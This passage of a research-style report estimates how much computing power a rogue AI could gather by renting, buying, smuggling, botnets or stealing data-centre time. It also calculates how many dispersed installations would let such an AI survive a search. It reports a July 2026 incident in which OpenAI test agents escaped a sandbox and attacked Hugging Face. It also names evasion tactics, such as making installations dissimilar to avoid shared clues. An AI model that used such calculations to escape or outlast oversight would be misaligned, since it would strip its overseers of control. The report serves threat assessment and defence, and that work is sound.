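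Changes to Monero itself may have stopped more campaigns than the bans did. The mining calculation changed three times in 2018 and 2019, and each time every miner had to update its software. Only 28% of the campaigns were active after the first change and 3.5% after the third. The changes probably weren't the only cause, since 63% of campaigns lasted less than a year anyway. Even an AI that nobody was hunting would lose machines to routine changes like these, though it could presumably update its software faster than most criminals.

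The 4% figure doesn't apply to accelerators. Ordinary processors can compete at mining Monero, but Bitcoin mining had already moved to specialised chips. The researchers found 1,535 campaigns that mined Bitcoin, and in the pools they could check, these had earned less than $5,000. AI is more like Bitcoin, because most of its computing power is in specialised chips that few people own. An AI could mine Monero on infected computers and spend the proceeds on specialised chips, but it wouldn't get many. At October's price, everything the 2,235 campaigns earned in nearly five years would be enough to rent about 2,400 H100s for one year.

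The Conficker worm began spreading among Windows computers in November 2008. F-Secure, a Finnish security company, guessed that it had infected 10 million computers by 23 January 2009, up from 2.4 million ten days earlier, according to The Register (2009). That was about 1% of the world's roughly one billion personal computers, measured as a share of machines rather than of computing power.

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) gives a lower figure, based on a more careful count in 62 countries. Infected machines regularly tried to contact the malware's makers, and defenders took over many of the internet addresses they called. The paper used records of those calls to count infections. At the peak, between 0.01% and just over 1% of a country's broadband subscribers had an infected machine, with a median of 0.1%. The count covered machines that called in an average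 hour and missed any that were switched off, so the true share was probably between 0.1% and 1%.

Unlike the Monero miners, Conficker's makers had many people after them. Microsoft and other companies formed a working group within about three months and cut off most of the infected machines from the makers. Microsoft also offered a $250,000 reward, and police in several countries arrested members of a related fraud ring in 2011. But the worm went on spreading without its makers until around the end of 2010, when it ran out of vulnerable machines. Asghari and colleagues describe its growth with a logistic curve:

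infected machines at time t = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here K is the largest number of machines the worm can infect, r is its growth rate, and t₀ is the time when it has infected half of K. Growth is exponential at first and slows toward zero as the number of infected machines approaches K. A rogue AI would therefore not grow without limit even if left alone, since K depends on how many machines have a weakness it can use. But an AI that kept finding new weaknesses could raise K, which Conficker couldn't do without its makers.

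Even ten million ordinary computers would be of little use to an AI that wanted to run copies of itself. If, as a guess, one in five had a gaming card with 12 GB of memory and 5% of an H100's computing power, the cards would in theory add up to 100,000 H100e, or about 0.3% of the 35 million running in autumn 2026.

A model with 1 TB of weights would have to be spread over 83 of these cards, mostly in different homes. If each home can send 2.5 megabytes a second and the result for each token takes 32 kilobytes, each home can pass on results for about 78 tokens a second, compared with 15,000 in the earlier data-centre example. If the model again uses a quarter of its parameters for each token, each card runs at about 0.5% of its peak speed, while the data-centre servers ran at 20% to 25%. All two million cards together would do about as much work as 2,000 H100s in a data centre.

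The copies would also be very slow. Each token has to cross 83 home connections, which takes 2.5 seconds at 30 milliseconds each, so a 1,000-token answer would take about 40 minutes. The AI could run much smaller models on single machines, but these wouldn't be copies of itself.

### Smuggled accelerators

Smugglers bring large numbers of the right kind of chip into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which examines the trade from both the diversion and the resale side, gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025.

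The first calculation starts from chips that left legitimate suppliers. Indictments and press investigations allege that nearly 300,000 H100e were diverted or went missing. The researchers guessed that 25% of the trade had been detected, with a range of 10% to 80%, partly because investigators catch about a quarter of tax evasion and a third of corporate fraud. After allowing for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, they estimated a total of about 530,000 H100e. The second calculation multiplies the number of dealers in China by how much each one sells, which gives about 700,000.

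The two results are close, but both depend on guesses about unobserved trade. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, had earlier estimated 452,000. His estimate and Epoch AI's count of dealers both build on the same work from CNAS, so his figure isn't independent support.

Newer evidence also suggests a large trade in smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. C4ADS (2026), an American group that investigates illicit trade, found further cases in six months of government records and thinks these cases almost certainly understate the total. Epoch AI's ownership data has included smuggled chips since 30 April (*Changelog*, 2026). Adding these chips to the 1.16 million H100e given earlier for Chinese companies brings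 China's holding to about 1.8 million, or 9% of the stock.

Chip smuggling into China shows no clear limit yet. Smugglers brought in the equivalent of about 159,000 H100s in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025, roughly keeping pace with the world stock, which was tripling. American prosecutors were pursuing the smugglers, but selling the chips inside China is legal. Epoch AI thinks the recent break-up of several large smuggling operations may have reduced the flow.

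Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged diversions. In the larger one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI counts this as 141,000 H100e, or 0.7% of the stock at the end of 2025. The other case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 GPUs, of which Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites.

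Most other deals were much smaller. One dealer told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000. A $120 million order was large enough that Nvidia sent staff to inspect the installation, so buying on that scale can attract a supplier's attention even when the chips come through smugglers.

Smuggled chips aren't free, however. Buyers in China may pay one and a half to two times the maker's price, and every middleman takes a cut. The trade shows that hundreds of thousands of accelerators can drop out of official records, but not that anyone could take them without paying.

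### Accelerators in other people's data centres

An AI could instead steal computing time on accelerators that are already running. This would give it hardware with enough memory and fast connections, and nobody would have to ship anything.

A rogue AI would have difficulty holding stolen chips because their owners watch them. A thousand H100s rent for about $66,000 a day at October's price, and capacity is sold out, so the AI would usually be taking computing time that a customer has paid for. The customer's work would slow down or stop, and somebody would complain. The owner of an infected home computer may notice only a noisier fan. Barnett points out that the vast majority of AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, where engineers watch the machines as part of their job.

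Smaller owners may be less careful. Companies other than the five hyperscalers own 29% of the stock, and universities, start-ups and firms that bought more chips than they needed may leave some idle for long periods. No one has published a measurement of how much accelerator time thieves take, so any estimate has to rely on weaker comparisons. The largest Monero campaign had about 1% of Monero's total. If an AI could take the same share of the capacity outside the hyperscalers, it would hold 0.3% of the world's stock, or around 100,000 H100e. This estimate is generous, because the chips' owners would lose far more than the Monero miners' victims did.

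### An AI on its developer's machines

An AI already running on its developer's hardware could hold up to the developer's whole fleet without taking chips from anywhere else. This route could give it far more chips than any other. OpenAI's fleet, for example, was 10% to 15% of the AI chips running worldwide at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI divided its computing about evenly in 2025 between research and serving customers. An AI that controlled only the research computing would therefore have had 5% to 7.5% of the world's stock. Other companies also run OpenAI's models for their own customers, on hardware that OpenAI doesn't operate and that may equal another quarter of its fleet. OpenAI is also paying to expand its fleet. Epoch AI reports that the company expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025.

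An AI that took over its developer's chips could quickly lose them all, because the developer and the cloud companies it rents from can switch them off. Taking over the whole fleet would also stop the company's products and research, so someone would notice within hours.

An incident in July 2026 gives some idea of how much computing power a rogue AI could use without anyone noticing. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models on its own systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an AI research institute, later investigated and found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face and about 1,200 had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, according to the Washington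 Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

Nearly all the computing power behind the attack was OpenAI's. The agents also ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Even if each had held eight H100s, which is unlikely, the total would be 328 chips, or about 0.001% of the world's stock.

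The agents probably used only a small part of OpenAI's fleet. If each of the 1,200 agents had needed its own copy of a 1 TB model, at 16 H100e per copy, they would have used 19,200 H100e, about 1% of what OpenAI had in December 2025. But many agents can share one copy, and if thirty had shared each copy, they would have needed only 640 H100e. A company running hundreds of thousands of chips for research could easily miss a load of that size, especially when it had started the agents itself.

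Hugging Face stopped the attack by cutting off the agents' access on 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. OpenAI had not yet realised that its own models were responsible. OpenAI later asked Hugging Face to cancel the access and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

These agents weren't rogue AIs in the full sense, because OpenAI had given them a hacking task and could have shut them down at any time. But that didn't help while OpenAI didn't know what they were doing. OpenAI acted once it found out, and in late August it was still holding back some of its work on new models. Axios also reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during testing.

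### Every route together

The shares in the table are this report's own estimates, based on the evidence above. Each is the share of the 35 million H100e running in autumn 2026 that a single AI might hold in its first few years if no one were hunting it. The low figures are for an AI with modest skills or little money, and the high figures are about the most that the evidence supports.

In the row for bought chips, the middle and high figures assume the AI spends $1 billion and $10 billion respectively. At the building costs given earlier, $1 billion pays for 18,000 to 31,000 H100e and their share of the site. For infected computers, the low and middle figures are estimates of the useful work the machines could do on a large model, while the high figure is their raw computing power. For stolen time, the middle figure is little more than a guess between two extremes.

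| Route | Low | Middle | High | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting | 0.006% | 0.1% | 1% | Rental prices, with spending of up to $10 billion a year | Whether the AI could earn the money and find chips to rent |
| Buying chips openly | 0.002% | 0.07% | 0.7% | A sale of about 800 H100s in Hong Kong, and the cost of new sites | Long waits for chips and power |
| Buying smuggled chips | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.4% | Typical dealers' orders, and the largest alleged diversion | How much smuggling nobody has detected |
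| Infected ordinary computers | 0.0006% | 0.006% | 0.3% | Conficker's size, and guesses about gaming cards | How many machines have a useful card |
| Stolen time in data centres | 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.3% | The 41 Hugging Face servers, and the largest Monero campaign | No direct measurement exists |
| The developer's own fleet | 0.002% | 0.1% | 15% | The July 2026 incident, and the size of OpenAI's fleet | The owners can switch it off |

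The first three rows can't be added together, because the AI can spend its money only once. The developer's fleet shouldn't be added to the other rows either. Most of its chips are in cloud companies' data centres, so they could be counted twice, and a developer that discovered the AI elsewhere would probably shut it out of the fleet.

However, an AI could combine one paid route with infected computers and stolen computing time. If it rented, the middle figures for the three sources would add up to about 0.13% of the world's stock, or some 45,000 H100e. The high figures would add up to 1.6%, or 560,000 H100e, but the AI would have to do extremely well at all three.

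## How little hardware makes an AI hard to dislodge

Whether a holding of about 45,000 H100e is small enough to be reassuring depends on what people want to do about the AI. They could try to find every copy, stop its growth or outlast it, and an AI could defeat one of these efforts but not the others.

### Three senses of "hard to dislodge"

An AI is hard to eradicate if it runs so many separate copies that a determined effort would probably miss some. Here, that means at least one copy would more likely than not still be running after governments and cloud companies had spent a year searching for the AI with every legal power they have.

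The Conficker worm was hard to dislodge. Millions of computers stayed infected years after defenders took over the addresses it contacted, according to *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), a study of police action against websites that sell cyberattacks. But Conficker wasn't hard to confine, because it stopped growing once it ran out of vulnerable machines.

An AI is hard to confine if it can keep gaining capacity faster than it loses it while others try to limit its hardware, money or access. For example, suppliers might refuse its orders, banks might close its accounts and data centres might wipe the copies they find. Chip smuggling into China has been hard to confine so far, since it kept growing while American prosecutors pursued the smugglers. But the smugglers depend entirely on chips that other people make, so the trade is nowhere near self-sufficient.

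An AI is self-sufficient if it can replace its own chips and power supply without human industry, and so keep running for many years after every chip maker and power company stops supplying it. Even the United States is not self-sufficient in accelerators, because it depends on factories in Taiwan, memory from South Korea and lithography machines from the Netherlands. An AI would need its own factories and everything that supplies them.

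An AI doesn't have to become hard to dislodge in this order. If it secretly took over its developer's fleet, it might grow very fast for a while, but a few companies could still switch off every copy in an afternoon.

Only the first of these conditions is easy to express as a number of chips. How hard an AI is to eradicate depends largely on how many separate installations it has, and each installation needs enough hardware to run the model. How well it can keep growing under pressure depends more on how it earns money and who will do business with it.

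### The smallest useful installation

Two servers with eight H100s each have 1.28 TB of memory, enough to hold the 1 TB of weights in the largest open models with a little working space. Four of Nvidia's newer B300s, with 288 GB each, would also be enough. In the 2024 debate about self-replicating AI, one participant said they had rented three eight-H100 servers the week before without any identity check. Renting three servers would be harder in the 2026 shortage, but it is a very small order.

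A copy that isn't running needs no accelerators, only 1 TB of storage, which fits on one hard drive. It can't earn money or make more copies until a person or a program loads it onto a machine that can run it. Because that could happen later, dormant copies are a reason to keep watching after a search ends.

Leading developers rarely publish the size of their models, so the hardware needed to run a stolen one is uncertain. One participant in the debate guessed 5 TB, at half a byte per parameter, and thought eight to twelve servers could hold it, though eight would only just be enough. The front-company example used a 10 TB model running on twenty servers, or 160 H100s, which have 12.8 TB of memory in total.

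In that example, the servers passed on 15,000 tokens a second, half of what their connection could carry in theory. Halving the rate isn't a generous allowance for delays, since many systems send each number as two bytes instead of one, which alone would halve the rate. A one-gigabit office connection would carry only an eighth as much as the one-gigabyte link in the example, because a gigabyte is eight gigabits. At 15,000 tokens a second, the chips do run at about 24% of their peak speed, in line with the 20% to 25% given earlier.

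But the calculation ignores the memory that each task needs while it runs, and including it changes the result a lot. A server has to read its half-terabyte of weights from memory for every batch of tokens. At an H100's rated 3.35 TB a second, eight chips take about 19 milliseconds to do this. For a server to reach 15,000 tokens a second, each batch must therefore contain about 280 tokens, each from a different task. Twenty servers would then be running 5,600 tasks at once, and the spare 2.8 TB of memory would give each task 500 MB.

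A model stores intermediate results for each token of a task's text so that it doesn't have to reprocess all the text for each new token. If these results take 100 kB per token (a guess, since designs differ severalfold), 500 MB holds about 5,000 tokens, or several pages. An agent that works on software for hours needs to store much more.

If each task needs 50,000 tokens of notes, the installation can run only 560 tasks at once. It then produces about 1,500 tokens a second, a tenth of the original figure, and uses about 2% of its chips' peak speed. Each task advances at two or three tokens a second, or roughly two words, but the installation is still running several hundred agents day and night. Replacing the H100s with the same number of H200s would leave 4.5 times as much spare memory.

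The lower output makes it harder for the AI to cover its costs. At October's price of $2.74 an hour, renting 160 H100s costs about $3.8 million a year. An installation producing 1,500 tokens a second would have to earn about $80 per million tokens to cover the rent, compared with $8 at the original speed. Much of an agent's output is reasoning and failed attempts, so customers would have to pay more than $80 per million tokens for the part they receive.

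Speed hardly matters for survival, because an installation that runs one task slowly is still a running copy. Memory determines how many chips an installation needs. Reasonable minimums are about 16 H100e for an open model and 160 for a much larger one, as long as the chips in each installation are close together.

### How many installations are enough

A hundred installations of the 10 TB model would need 16,000 H100e, which is 0.08% of the 20 million that makers had sold by the end of 2025, or about 0.05% of the 35 million running in autumn 2026. One hundred is an assumption, within the range of dozens to hundreds suggested in the 2024 debate.

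How many it really needs depends on how good the search is. If searchers find each installation with probability p, and finding one doesn't help them find another, then with n installations

chance that at least one survives = 1 − pⁿ

If searchers have a 99% chance of finding each of 100 installations, there is a 63% chance that at least one survives. If they have a 99.9% chance of finding each one, the chance that any survive falls to about 10%. The table shows how many installations would give the AI slightly better than even odds of keeping at least one.

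| Chance of finding each installation | Installations needed | H100e, 1 TB model | H100e, 10 TB model | Share of 35 million, 10 TB model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 112 | 1,120 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 14 | 224 | 2,240 | 0.006% |
| 99% | 69 | 1,104 | 11,040 | 0.03% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 11,088 | 110,880 | 0.3% |

Nobody has measured how well a worldwide search for AI installations would work. Epoch AI guessed that investigators had detected about 25% of chip smuggling, although those investigators weren't trying to find every chip. A search would have to do far better to find 99%, and even then the AI could survive with a few hundredths of a percent of the world's hardware.

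The formula's weakness is its assumption that the installations are independent. They might all run the same unusual software, be paid for from linked accounts or rely on the same human helpers, and any of these could lead searchers from one installation to all the others. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a shared clue exposes every installation. Then even a million installations would give the AI at most a 60% chance of survival, and the hundred in the example would give it a 38% chance instead of 63%. An AI trying to survive would therefore gain more from making its installations different from one another than from adding more of the same kind.

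However, installations that share no accounts and rarely communicate can't easily pool their money, move work to wherever chips are cheap, or warn each other. Each one has to be competent enough to keep itself going. At October's prices, a hundred independent installations would cost about $380 million a year in total for the 10 TB model, or $38 million for the 1 TB model.

### Why models may need less hardware over time

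Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to train a model to a given ability falls 3- to 60-fold each year. At those rates, reaching the same ability two years later would take between 1/9 and 1/3,600 of the original training computing. These savings do not carry over directly to running the model, so one cannot simply divide the 160 chips by 9 or 3,600.

A standard approximation shows why:

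operations to train ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

operations to run ≈ 2 × parameters, for each token

Developers who want the best model for a fixed amount of training compute usually increase the parameters and the training tokens in proportion. If better methods let them reach the same ability with a third of the training compute, they can cut both parameters and tokens by a factor of about 1.7, the square root of 3. The 10 TB model would shrink to 5.8 TB and need about 92 H100s instead of 160. If the methods reduced training compute 60-fold, the model would shrink by a factor of nearly 8 and need about 21 H100s.

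Many improvements don't follow this pattern. If better data lets a model of the same size learn from fewer tokens, training takes less computation, but running the model takes as much as before. A model that uses only some of its parameters for each token needs less arithmetic, but all its weights still have to be in memory. Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer, which Barnett treats as a separate way of improving models. This needs no extra memory for weights, but every task takes more computation.

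The hardware needed to run a model can also shrink faster than the hardware needed to train one. Developers can train a small model for much longer than would be efficient if only training compute mattered, or teach it to imitate a large one. Storing each parameter in half a byte instead of one byte halves the size of the weights without retraining, usually with some loss of quality.

A rogue AI wouldn't automatically benefit from any of this, because its weights don't shrink when somebody else finds a better method. It could compress itself or train a smaller successor, though training one might take far more hardware than the AI needs to run itself. It could also switch to someone else's newer open model, but that model wouldn't share its goals unless the AI could change the model to have them. The minimum hardware for an AI of a given ability will probably fall by more than half within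 a few years, but an AI that had already gone rogue might take much longer to benefit.

### What happened after takedowns

Takedowns of criminal networks show how hard it is to remove something from many computers at once. *Assessing the Aftermath* reports that many internet routers infected by the malware VPNFilter were still compromised two years after defenders disrupted it. LockBit, a ransomware group, was back one week after police in several countries jointly attacked its systems. The paper itself studies a police operation that seized websites selling attacks on other sites. Visits to those websites fell sharply, but the number of attacks recovered, probably because customers still wanted them.

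*Marked for Disruption* (2021), which traces criminal networks that spread malware, cites earlier research in which most takedowns had little effect after six weeks. Operations in which police seized something worked best in the long run. Operators who stay free after a partial takedown may also rebuild with stronger defences, making the next attempt harder.

LockBit is a better guide to a rogue AI than Conficker or VPNFilter. Most computers infected with Conficker were harmless because nobody could give them new instructions. The people behind LockBit could start again. A surviving copy of an AI could too, because it would be both the malware and its operator. If a search removed 95 of 100 installations and the number left then doubled every month, the AI would be back to 100 in a little over four months. If the number doubled only every six months, rebuilding would take more than two years,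 which would leave time for another search.

Owners watch accelerators much more closely than home computers and routers, so copies of an AI on stolen chips would probably not last as long as botnets do. An AI that rents chips avoids that problem but leaves a trail of invoices and bank payments.

### Whether more copies are easier to find

A sceptic in the 2024 debate objected that the more work a rogue AI does, the easier it is to detect and shut down. This is partly right. If each installation has a 1% chance of being noticed in a given month, an AI with one installation will probably go unnoticed for years, but an AI with a hundred has a 63% chance of having at least one noticed in the first month.

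But after noticing an installation, defenders who want to eradicate the AI still have to find every copy and get someone to remove it. With Conficker, defenders could see which machines were infected because those machines were calling addresses the defenders had taken over. But internet providers may have had less reason to clean up these machines than ones that sent spam, according to *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016).

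The objection is weaker still if, as assumed, nobody is hunting the AI, because a cloud company that finds one installation will remove it without looking for the other 99. Detection becomes much more dangerous to the AI once someone investigates, because the machine they found may hold payment records, passwords and messages to other copies. If nobody investigates until the AI has a hundred installations, it will still have a good chance of surviving.

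The sceptic's point is stronger when applied to growth. A scattered AI can stay small and quiet for a long time, but to keep adding chips it has to keep finding customers, opening accounts and dealing with suppliers, and anyone it deals with might refuse it or report it. So an AI could become hard to eradicate long before it becomes hard to confine.

### Extreme options against a scattered AI

If an AI is already running in many countries, governments might consider measures that take effect worldwide at once. Vermeer (2025) examines three such measures for RAND in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He chose ones that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice against an AI that threatened human survival or the continuity of government.

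One way to dislodge a rogue AI is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics below. A single explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Even then, many computers might survive, since a windowless building with metal walls cuts the strength of the pulse about tenfold. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

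Another option is to shut down the internet. The United States might do this by attacking the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters there. But other computers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting the physical connections would be harder still, because there are more than 600 undersea cables in service or planned and over a thousand exchange points. Vermeer stresses that a shutdown would contain the AI without eradicating it. People would then have to find and remove the AI's copies without the internet.

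The last option is to use other AI. Defenders could release programs that spread across computers and use up the capacity the rogue AI would otherwise use, or programs that search for its copies and delete them. Vermeer thinks these are more promising than the other two options, but they don't exist yet and could get out of control themselves. The rogue AI's small size would help, because defenders could use hundreds of times as much computing power as an AI with 16,000 H100e. However, the extra computing power helps only if they can reach the machines where the rogue AI is running.

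Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to work reliably. He left out more local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, so his conclusion doesn't mean that every scattered AI is impossible to remove. Those measures would work well against a hundred installations at known addresses. He also makes the severe assumption that the AI can survive and function without human maintainers, which comes close to self-sufficiency. A smaller AI that still rents its machines could lose many of them if their owners cancelled its contracts.

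Even if a search found every copy of a rogue AI, governments would have trouble confirming it. Barnett argues that nobody can yet verify that every copy of a model is gone. Developers train a model on many machines at once and save many versions of it, so many copies exist before its release. Somebody may also have copied the weights before monitoring began. Barnett mainly discusses how one country could prove to another that it had deleted a dangerous model, and his argument doesn't show that a hidden copy exists in any particular case. But a government that can't rule one out has to keep watching every machine that could run it. The accelerators in use in autumn 2026 could be divided into more than two million groups of 16.

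### Whether models have the skills

Besides having enough hardware, an AI must pay bills, replace lost servers and recover from its own mistakes to keep a hundred installations running for months. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, but that leading systems still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer tasks. They also had difficulty reasoning about physical space, which an AI would need to do well to maintain its own hardware.

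That report came out in February 2026, and models have improved considerably since then. In later tests, described in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues found that some models could copy themselves between deliberately weak test machines without human help. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats such research as evidence about separate abilities that does not show current systems could cause a full loss of control. Real targets have defences, and a copy that starts successfully still has to stay running.

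The most direct assessment is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which METR tested the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and received private information about how the companies monitored them. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made these deployments highly robust against efforts to find and stop them. The companies could withdraw from the exercise without METR disclosing it, and could ask METR to leave out private information, but METR stands by its conclusions.

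METR expected rogue AI deployments to become substantially more robust within months, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July still depended on OpenAI's hardware.

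## Whether the limits bind before or after the AI is entrenched

Chips and power would stop a rogue AI from growing forever. The case against relying on them is that they stop it too late:

1. An AI becomes hard to eradicate with a small, fixed amount of hardware.
2. It could reach a much larger amount than that.
3. If nobody hunts it, it passes the smaller amount on the way to the larger one.
4. So scarcity limits how big the AI gets, but doesn't stop it from becoming entrenched.

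The conclusion is probably right for an AI that can grow, if "entrenched" only means hard to eradicate. The third premise is the weakest, because a small AI may die out instead of growing. If "entrenched" means strong enough to beat the people defending against it, the argument mostly fails.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI starts with one installation of 160 H100e and becomes hard to eradicate once it has a hundred of them, or 16,000 H100e. Suppose also that it can never hold more than 5% of the world's stock, which starts at 20 million H100e and doubles every seven months. If the AI's holding doubles every d months, then

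months to entrenchment = d × log₂(16,000 ÷ 160) ≈ 6.6 × d

months to the limit = log₂(1,000,000 ÷ 160) ÷ (1/d − 1/7) ≈ 12.6 ÷ (1/d − 1/7)

The first line shows that growing a hundredfold takes 6.6 doublings. In the second line, one million is 5% of the starting stock, and subtracting 1/7 accounts for the limit growing too.

| Holding doubles every | Entrenched after | Reaches 5% after | Share of stock when entrenched |
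|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 7 months | 15 months | 0.04% |
| 3 months | 20 months | 66 months | 0.01% |
| 6 months | 40 months | 44 years | 0.0015% |
| 7 months | 46 months | never | 0.0008% |

In the last row, the AI doubles every seven months, only as fast as everyone else, so its share never rises above its initial 0.0008%. It still reaches a hundred installations in under four years.

A doubling time of one month is hard to believe in the 2026 market. Just before it became entrenched, the AI would have to find about 8,000 H100e in one month, but half the providers SemiAnalysis asked didn't have 64. Doubling every three months would be a little faster than Anthropic's revenue grew in 2025, and doubling every six months would be about as fast as OpenAI's computing grew, though the AI would start from a far smaller base than either company.

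The 66-month figure is not a literal forecast either, because by then the world's stock would be 14 billion H100e, which would need more than three times the world's electricity at today's efficiency. If the stock grew only 1.7-fold a year, the AI would reach 5% after about 47 months, still more than two years after it became entrenched.

### How far apart the two amounts are

The 5% limit makes the argument look stronger than it is, because an AI that has to fund itself probably couldn't get close to 5%. The middle estimate for one that combines renting with infected computers and stolen computing time was 0.13% of the stock, or about 45,000 H100e in autumn 2026. That is less than three times the 16,000 it needs to become entrenched, so "much larger" in the second premise is an exaggeration.

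At the low estimates, an AI with modest skills might get about 2,700 H100e, a sixth of what it would need for a hundred installations of a 10 TB model. Most of that would come in rentals of 64 chips at a time, and 64 H100s have only about 5 TB of memory, too little to hold the model. An AI with 1 TB of weights would need only 1,600 H100e for a hundred installations, so even the low estimate would be enough.

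The first premise also depends on how good the search is. If searchers had a 99.9% chance of finding each installation, the AI would need about 111,000 H100e to have better than even odds of keeping at least one. That is more than twice the middle estimate, so in this case scarcity would stop the AI before it became entrenched.

But a limit on the AI's share of the world's chips might only delay entrenchment. The AI needs a fixed number of chips, and a given share contains more chips as the world's stock grows. If the AI kept 0.13% of a stock that doubled every seven months, it would have 111,000 H100e after nine months. At the same growth rate, the weaker AI would grow from 2,700 to 16,000 H100e in 18 months if it kept its share.

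A limit on the AI's income would work better. If the weaker AI never earned more than it does at the start, it would gain only from cheaper computing, at about 30% a year, and would take about seven years to reach 16,000 H100e.

Barnett makes a similar point about tracking chips. Most of the world's AI chips are in American data centres, but the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly. Enough untracked chips can defeat a restriction even if they are a small share of the total.

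### When growth stalls first

An AI that can't cover its costs never reaches any of these limits. The 160 H100s in its first installation cost about $74,000 a week to rent. If they run 560 tasks at once, as in the earlier example with long tasks, each task has to bring in about $130 a week, or less than 80 cents an hour.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), which examines whether AI agents could support themselves, cites a report of an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. If each of the 560 tasks earned that much, the installation would make $112,000 a week, about 50% more than its rent. But it would be publishing over a million blog posts a week, all competing for readers, so its earnings per post would surely fall sharply. The $200 figure also comes from one agent's good week, which makes it weak evidence of what hundreds of agents could earn for years.

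An AI that rents computing power by the month, earns a 50% margin and reinvests everything doubles the computing power it rents every 1.7 months and is entrenched in less than a year. If competition cuts the margin to 5%, it doubles every 14 months and takes nearly eight years to become entrenched. If, at that margin, it also loses a tenth of its installations each month to security teams, closed accounts and its own mistakes, it shrinks by about 5% a month.

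Even an AI that grows on average may have bad luck early on, when it has only one installation to lose. If installations fail independently, then

chance of dying out = rate at which an installation is lost ÷ rate at which it starts new ones

Suppose an AI starts with one installation and loses an average of 10% of its installations a month. If their number still doubles every three months, the chance that it eventually loses them all is about 31%. If the number doubles every seven months, the chance is about 52%. An AI that starts with ten installations is very unlikely to lose them all at either growth rate.

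Starting small may be a bigger handicap than these figures suggest. In Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, the chance that a group of agents breaks into new machines rises with the size of the group. Their equation for the number of agents N is

change in N per period = N × (κ × p(N) − μ)

Here p(N) is the chance that N agents working together succeed in a given period, κ is the number of new agents per existing agent if they do, and μ is the fraction of agents lost. The group grows only if p(N) is greater than μ ÷ κ. When agents work together, there can be a critical size below which the group dies out and above which it grows, which ecologists call a strong Allee effect. If the agents worked separately, p wouldn't depend on N, so the group's size wouldn't affect whether it grew or shrank.

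Crawley and Tanaka model breaking in as a search through possible sequences of actions. Each further step multiplies the number of sequences, so the work grows exponentially with depth, while each step solves only a constant fraction of the remaining cases. Adding agents therefore helps less and less. In a simple version,

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × N^(−γ)

where p₁ is the chance for one agent and γ measures how much extra agents help.

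Suppose each agent in the model is one installation of the rogue AI, with illustrative values of 10% for p₁, 0.05 for γ and 0.5 for κ. The critical size is about 11 installations if the AI loses 10% of them per period, but about 150, or 24,000 H100e, if it loses 15%. A modest improvement in ordinary security that raised losses from 10% to 15% could therefore make even an AI with a hundred installations shrink, without anyone hunting it.

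Crawley and Tanaka deliberately keep the model simple and don't offer it as a forecast. It leaves out scarcity, because κ stays the same however many machines the agents have already taken. It also leaves out any rise in losses as the group grows and attracts more attention. Including either would make growth harder for a large group.

But an AI doesn't have to grow to the critical size on its own. OpenAI itself had started the roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages during the July 2026 attack. If a group that large escaped with enough hardware to run on, it might begin well above the critical size.

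Working together is also risky for the installations, because the messages they exchange could help an investigator trace them. The AI might therefore need to grow first and separate its installations afterwards.

### If entrenchment means outmatching the defenders

An AI can be very hard to find and still too weak to do much. If it counts as entrenched only once it can overpower the people and AI systems defending against it, it needs a certain share of the world's chips, so the number it needs grows as the world's stock does.

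Suppose the AI has a share s of the world's AI computing, and defenders devote a fraction c of the rest to stopping it. If attack is easier than defence, each of the AI's chips is worth a of the defenders' chips. The AI outmatches them if

a × s > c × (1 − s)

The table shows how large an advantage the AI would need. The first two shares are the middle and high estimates for an AI that combines several routes.

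| AI's share | Defenders use all the rest | Defenders use 10% | Defenders use 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13% | 770 | 77 | 7.7 |
| 1.6% | 62 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| 5% | 19 | 1.9 | 0.2 |

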